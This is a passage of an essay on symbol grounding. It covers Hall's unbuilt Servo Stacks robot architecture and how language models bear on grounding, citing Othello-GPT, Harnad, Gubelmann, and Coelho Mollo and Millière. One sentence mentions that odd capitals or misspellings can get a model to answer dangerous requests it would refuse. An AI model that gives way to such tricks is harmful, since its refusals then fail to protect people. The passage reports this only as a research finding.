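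The connection between this design and formalist float is an inference. A sigma's memory of grasping includes the sensor readings from when the gripper closed, whereas SHRDLU's record of a grasp could never turn out wrong. If a wooden block slips, the robot can notice the failure because the new readings differ from the remembered ones, and it can store the failure as another case. The robot would also use the same memories to see, imagine and perform a grasp, so nobody would have to connect the concept to the world afterwards.

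If the machinery is enough, as Hall's point about the paraplegic implies, then a copy of the robot's memories would keep its meanings on a computer without cameras or arms. In principle, so would an identical set that someone had typed in by hand. A defender of SHRDLU could then object that Winograd typed in some machinery too. The best answer is probably that the copied memories would work once someone connected a camera and an arm, and SHRDLU would not. The same answer applied to Sloman's program with only a terminal. On this reading, a symbol floats when the machinery behind it could not handle its referent, whether or not the referent is present.

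Another of Hall's reasons for using a body was communication. A robot that developed in roughly the same order as a human mind would be more likely to mean what people mean. He predicted that a robot without humanlike control of its hands would never get the "accent" right in sign language.

### "Dutch the blue blog"

Hall's planned testbed was a robot with only a head, arms and torso, in the style of Cog, a humanoid that Rodney Brooks and colleagues built at MIT. It was meant to match SHRDLU using real blocks and to hold its conversations aloud.

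Hall describes what should happen when the robot hears "Dutch the blue blog". Some sigmas store words as sequences of speech sounds, and others store sentences as sequences of words. "Dutch" and "touch" both fit the sounds fairly well, so they become partly active. The system then runs the candidate meanings in simulate mode, at a high level only, to see which is within the robot's experience. The robot has touched blue blocks but has never dutched anything. This strengthens "touch" and weakens "dutch", so the robot hears "Touch the blue block".

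Hall acknowledges that SHRDLU also consulted its model of the blocks while it analysed a sentence, whereas the robot would consult its memories of handling blocks. The robot could mishear any request it had never met before. Hall's design partly guards against this, because expectations from higher levels act on a sigma only weakly and a clear enough sound can override them.

### How much the designers would still supply

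A sigma with an empty memory can do nothing, so somebody has to provide the first records. Hall calls this starting set the autogenous kernel and takes the idea from his 1999 paper on self-replicating manufacturing systems, in which a small core builds extensions that are better at building further ones. The robot's kernel would contain records for waving its arms and learning to follow them with its eyes, as infants do, and records for basic operations on active subnet configurations.

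The robot would then extend itself by running standard pattern-finding methods, more or less at random, on all the signals in the system to propose new sigmas. Each new sigma would predict what happens next, and an internal market would favor those that predicted well. A sigma with few memories could also improve through play, by deliberately producing situations it had no record of.

Hall had already made this kind of autogeny the aim of VARIAC, an experimental architecture he described in 2008. He pursued it because he thought existing learning programs were "wind-up toys" that could learn only the kinds of things their designers had envisioned.

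The kernel breaks Taddeo and Floridi's rule against installing meanings in advance, so Servo Stacks might seem to be another wind-up toy. The arm-waving records are a fairly minor problem, because the robot can see when they are wrong and add better ones from experience. Hall's diagram of the kernel is more troubling, because it labels parts of the system as phonemes, letters, words, shapes and objects. Programmers who build in a level for letters have already decided that there are letters. Hall saw this difficulty and asked where a robot's idea of three-dimensional space would come from. He answered that it would come from the pattern-finding methods and the market.

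Prediction is a good test for new concepts because it doesn't depend on what the designers had in mind. But something also has to determine which predictions are worth making, since a shadow creeping across the laboratory wall is predictable but useless to the robot. In Hall's market, the motivations do this by supplying the money at the top. He admits that they were "a very simplistic stub" that paid for answering questions and carrying out requests. Which concepts survived would therefore depend largely on what people asked for, and the designers probably contributed more by choosing these motivations than through the arm-waving.

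Hall also concedes that his way of dividing experience into separate memories was "frankly ad hoc". The engine example doesn't show this problem, because it assumes that somebody has already decided to treat the climb from 1,000 to 1,500 as one case rather than five smaller ones. The man who whistles after stacking his blocks raises the same problem, which Hall still presented as an obstacle in 2011. He also expected computing power to be a bottleneck, but he considered this a good sign, because he would have been suspicious of a theory of the brain that fitted easily on the computers of the day.

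### No sign that the robot was built

Hall does not appear to have built the robot or published any results from Servo Stacks. The 2009 paper mentions "current" and "early" experiments without saying how they turned out. DBLP lists an earlier paper on the architecture, from 2008, as one page long. When readers objected that building robots would slow AI down, Hall answered in another Foresight Institute post that suitable bodies already existed, citing Cog, NASA's Robonaut and a few commercial models, all built by others. He preferred robots bolted to a table, because no mobile robot could carry enough computing power.

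Hall's publication list in *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2012, has no later paper on Servo Stacks, and his summary of his scientific accomplishments leaves it out. In the 2011 paper on imitation, Hall says that he was experimenting with lists of numbers as representations, but he reports no trials with a robot. There is therefore no evidence that a network of sigmas would have formed a concept its designers had not thought of, or learned to stack two blocks. In the Foresight Institute post about sweeping, Hall wrote that efforts to build general learning machines were "less than babies at the moment".

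## Language models as a test of the complaint

Winograd wrote an entry for every block SHRDLU could talk about, and Hall wanted a robot to learn about blocks by handling them. Language models first learned to talk about blocks, and nearly everything else, from text alone. Engineers train a model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage and adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct piece slightly more likely. They repeat this over trillions of pieces. The model represents each piece as a long list of numbers called a vector, and pieces that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

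Complaint (a) was that a designer supplies the meaning of a program's symbols, and complaint (b) was that the program has no link to the world through perception and action. A model trained only on text is a real counterpart of the imaginary program that sorts signs on clay tablets, because it formed its own categories but has never seen or touched anything.

### Categories that nobody programmed

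Some of the clearest evidence on (a) comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The model received no rules and no picture of the board. Yet Neel Nanda and colleagues could read from its internal activity which squares held the current player's discs, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When they altered the activity so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the new position.

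Word vectors show something similar on a larger scale. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This is the same arithmetic as Hall's analogical quadrature, except that the coordinates are also learned in training.

Defenders of symbolic theories used to argue that only a system with explicit symbols could combine familiar ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from a few examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neural networks now do all of this to a considerable degree. Even for GPT-2, an early model, about 67 per cent of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. But odd capitals or misspellings can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request it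 would otherwise refuse, and models need trillions of words where a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

Griffiths and colleagues add that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. So people did supply many of the categories, but as writers rather than programmers. A model that learns "red" from text picks up a distinction English speakers had already drawn. Children get many of their categories the same way, so this is a weak reason to press complaint (a). The designers still choose the text and the training goal, but they no longer have to add "wet" or "fragile" by hand. Most of the recent debate is about a separate question, whether the categories mean anything to the model itself.

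### Harnad's minimal grounding set

In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) denies that ChatGPT understands anything, though he admits that nobody understands how it does what it does. He distinguishes two versions of Turing's test. A machine passes the first, T2, if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass the second, T3, it must also perceive and act as people do, with its words tied to those abilities. The grounding problem concerns only words with referents, such as "cat", and he estimates that these make up 95 per cent or more of the vocabulary. Words such as "if" have only rules of use, which settles the doubt his 1990 paper left about "not" and "all".

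Not all words with referents need to be learned through direct contact with the world. Harnad's minimal grounding set, or MinSet, is a smallest set of words from which all the others can be defined, roughly one per cent of the words in the dictionary study. The speaker must have learned to recognise and deal with the referents of these words. A text-only model has not learned any word this way. On Harnad's account, it does well because it draws on text written by people who have. In a preprint of the same work, *Language Writ Large* (2024), he lists MinSets among nine factors that may help to explain the models' success.

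In 1990 Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from Chinese texts alone. Language models have since learned to write Chinese well from text. If learning Chinese means using it well, he was wrong. His claim is still defensible only if learning the language also requires knowing what its words refer to.

Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, tested how well a program could tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones when only a few were grounded. He used 30 English words, half very pleasant ("vacation", "hug") and half very unpleasant ("maggot", "poverty"). Before any grounding, each word's label is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. He then "grounded" some words at random by giving the program their correct labels, and the program gave every other word the label of the grounded word with the most similar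 vector.

With no grounded words, the vectors removed none of the uncertainty, because they show which words are similar but not which group is pleasant. With two grounded words, the average uncertainty fell to 0.674 bits, compared with about 0.93 without the vectors. The gain would be larger if the two words were always one pleasant and one unpleasant, but in nearly half of random draws they are the same kind, and every remaining word then gets the same label. Louwerse instead used the vectors to compare each word with "positive" and "negative", and this sorted all 30 words correctly except "comatose".

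This fits Harnad's picture of a large structure that needs a few fixed points. But pleasantness is one narrow part of meaning, and the experiment used simple vectors that give each word a single fixed position. More importantly, the program never encountered a maggot, and its only grounding was labels taken from people's ratings. The experiment supports the claim that something outside the text must fix the interpretation, but leaves open whether it has to come through the senses.

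### Gubelmann's case that the problem does not apply

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away when the other islander asked how to fight off an attacking bear with sticks, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

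Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, lets the octopus listen to two more islanders, who are experts at fighting bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. He argues that the octopus could then give excellent advice, even though it has no more experience of sticks than before. The record of language models since 2020 supports this. He concludes that anyone who still worries about grounding has a philosophical problem in mind, not an engineering one, and he offers two reasons to drop it.

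Gubelmann's first reason is that words get their meaning from the shared norms of the people who use them, and don't need a separate link to things. "This is a dog" means something because English speakers have rules for when to claim it. Those rules leave patterns in text, and a model can learn the rules from those patterns.

Gubelmann's second reason is that Harnad's target was Fodor's theory of inner symbols, and a neural network shouldn't be assumed to have such symbols without a reason. Fodor posited them in people to explain how we can produce endless new thoughts and combine them systematically. In 2024, Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that language models could do either, though he granted that he would have to reconsider if good reasons to posit inner symbols turned up.

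The evidence that Griffiths and colleagues collected undercuts that second argument as he stated it, but it may still support the conclusion. They hold that a network can have these abilities without symbols, so the abilities are no longer a reason to posit symbols. However, some researchers who examine models' inner workings describe parts of the models as implementing a form of symbol processing.

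Harnad replies in a blog dialogue, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, that understanding is a question about cognition, not about how well a tool works. He argues that a system can mean what it says only if, for at least a MinSet of words, it has "the capacity to detect and interact with their referents in the world". Gubelmann would presumably answer that this assumes the theory of meaning he rejects.

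A better objection uses his own example, "this is a dog." The norms for saying this include calling something a dog when it is in front of you and withdrawing the claim when it turns out to be a fox. A model trained only on text can describe these norms in detail but cannot follow them unaided. So even if meaning is only norm-governed use, part of that use requires perception, and complaint (b) applies again in this form.

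### Vectors in place of symbols

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's vectors could refer to anything without a human interpreter, since a vector has no more obvious connection to a horse than the token HORSE has. They call this the vector grounding problem and think that text-trained models can partly solve it.

They find that people use "grounding" for a word's connection to any of five things: a thing in the world, a sensory representation, other words, a conversation partner's understanding of it, or an entry in a database. They argue that only the first, referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem of symbols defined only by other symbols. In their view, Harnad's own proposal supplies only the sensory kind, since connecting "horse" to an internal image doesn't explain what connects the image to horses. Harnad could fairly reply that horses cause the image.

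Their own test has two parts. First, an internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function, as pumping blood is the heart's function because pumping is why hearts persisted. Having a function makes error possible, because a state that is supposed to track something can fail to. SHRDLU's record of a grasp had no such standard to meet, and nothing could make it false.

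On the first part, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model is connected to the world only through people. But most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their remarks about it still refer to uranium. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. It argues that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it, because people have already put the meaning into the text, and that models can only subtract from that meaning by making things up. The claim that models can only subtract is too strong, because a model that combines facts from two books into a correct conclusion found in neither has added something. The uranium example is also limited, because people who have never seen uranium have seen metal and felt heat.

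The second part is harder to satisfy, because the immediate function of the training is only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two ways to satisfy it. One is through prediction itself, when the most efficient way to predict a text is to track the facts behind it. Othello-GPT is their best case, and they expect this to happen only in limited domains, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's. A list of moves also determines the Othello position completely, which no text does for a real tabletop.

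The other route is the later training, in which people compare pairs of answers and engineers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. If the raters prefer true answers, the adjustment favours internal states that track the facts. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a marginal procedure could hardly make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. The reasonable reply to him is that how impressive an answer is and whether it refers to anything are separate questions. A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe. If they all thought whales were fish, the training would favour saying so, and the model's states would have the function of tracking the raters' opinion at least as much as the facts about whales.

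Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory depends on history, so they say that an untrained model whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would refer to nothing. If Hall means that meaning lies in the machinery, his view implies the opposite, because the two models would do exactly the same things.

### Grounding as several requirements

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question with a set of requirements, which they apply to a stated task and kind of meaning. They split one requirement, faithfulness, in two. Their verdicts on a model trained only on text are roughly these:

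| Requirement | What it demands | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The system's own mechanisms do the work and, in the strong form, it acquired them by learning or evolution | Strong form for language, weak form for claims about the world |
| Preservation | Single words keep their intended meanings | Mostly met |
| Faithfulness: match | Whole expressions come out with the intended meaning | Good on familiar kinds of text |
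| Faithfulness: origin | Training selected a mechanism because it brought success, and switching it off reduces success | Possible for language tasks, lacking for tasks in the world |
| Robustness | Small disturbances cause small changes in meaning | Good for typing errors, poor for hostile prompts |
| Compositionality | The meaning of the whole follows from the parts | Useful but imperfect |

The two complaints fall on different rows, (a) under authenticity and (b) under the origin of faithfulness. SHRDLU would have only weak authenticity because its lexicon was written by hand, while a language model has the strong form, at least for language. But nothing in a text-only model developed because it helped to find mugs, as the command "pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl" requires, so Quigley and Maynard class such a model as "fluent empty" on tasks in the world.

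They present the scheme as idealised, and most of these verdicts are reasoned expectations, not measurements. The row on origin is especially hard to check, because doing so requires finding the responsible mechanism among billions of numbers and knowing why training produced it. They also disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about origin, regarding the link between human feedback and truth as indirect unless the training includes interaction with the world.

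### Models that see or act

Unlike SHRDLU, a text-trained model can make some use of a camera once engineers connect one. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems such as Flamingo, whose engineers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a connection between it and a network that processes images. If a symbol floats when the machinery behind it could not handle its referent, the original model's words were not entirely floating. Part of this ability came from the image network, which was already trained.

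Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Their example is CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and can be right or wrong only about whether they match. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree and assumes that current methods of adding senses to language models produce a shallow kind. Still, a photograph of a mug is a more direct trace of the mug than a sentence about it, and a model that takes in photographs can misdescribe the things they show.

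Griffiths and colleagues report that models handling both text and images can draw combinations that hardly anyone has photographed, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. But the models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and they have trouble with requests that combine many attributes or describe something statistically rare. People and models performed comparably at checking whether a generated image matches its description.

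If a model is asked for a red mug and paints the bowl red instead, its connection between words and pictures is unreliable but not missing. Models can check images against descriptions about as well as people do, which they could not do without such a connection. People misperceive things too, and nobody concludes from an optical illusion that their words are ungrounded. Even flawless vision would not satisfy Harnad, because his T3 also requires action.

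Models that write and run computer programs do act, in a limited setting. If such a model records that its program works and the program then crashes, the error message shows that the record is wrong, much as a dropped block would show that a robot's record of holding it is wrong. The model's words for files and programs therefore have a working link to the things they refer to inside the computer. The same feedback doesn't link "mug" or "block" to physical objects until the model also controls an arm.
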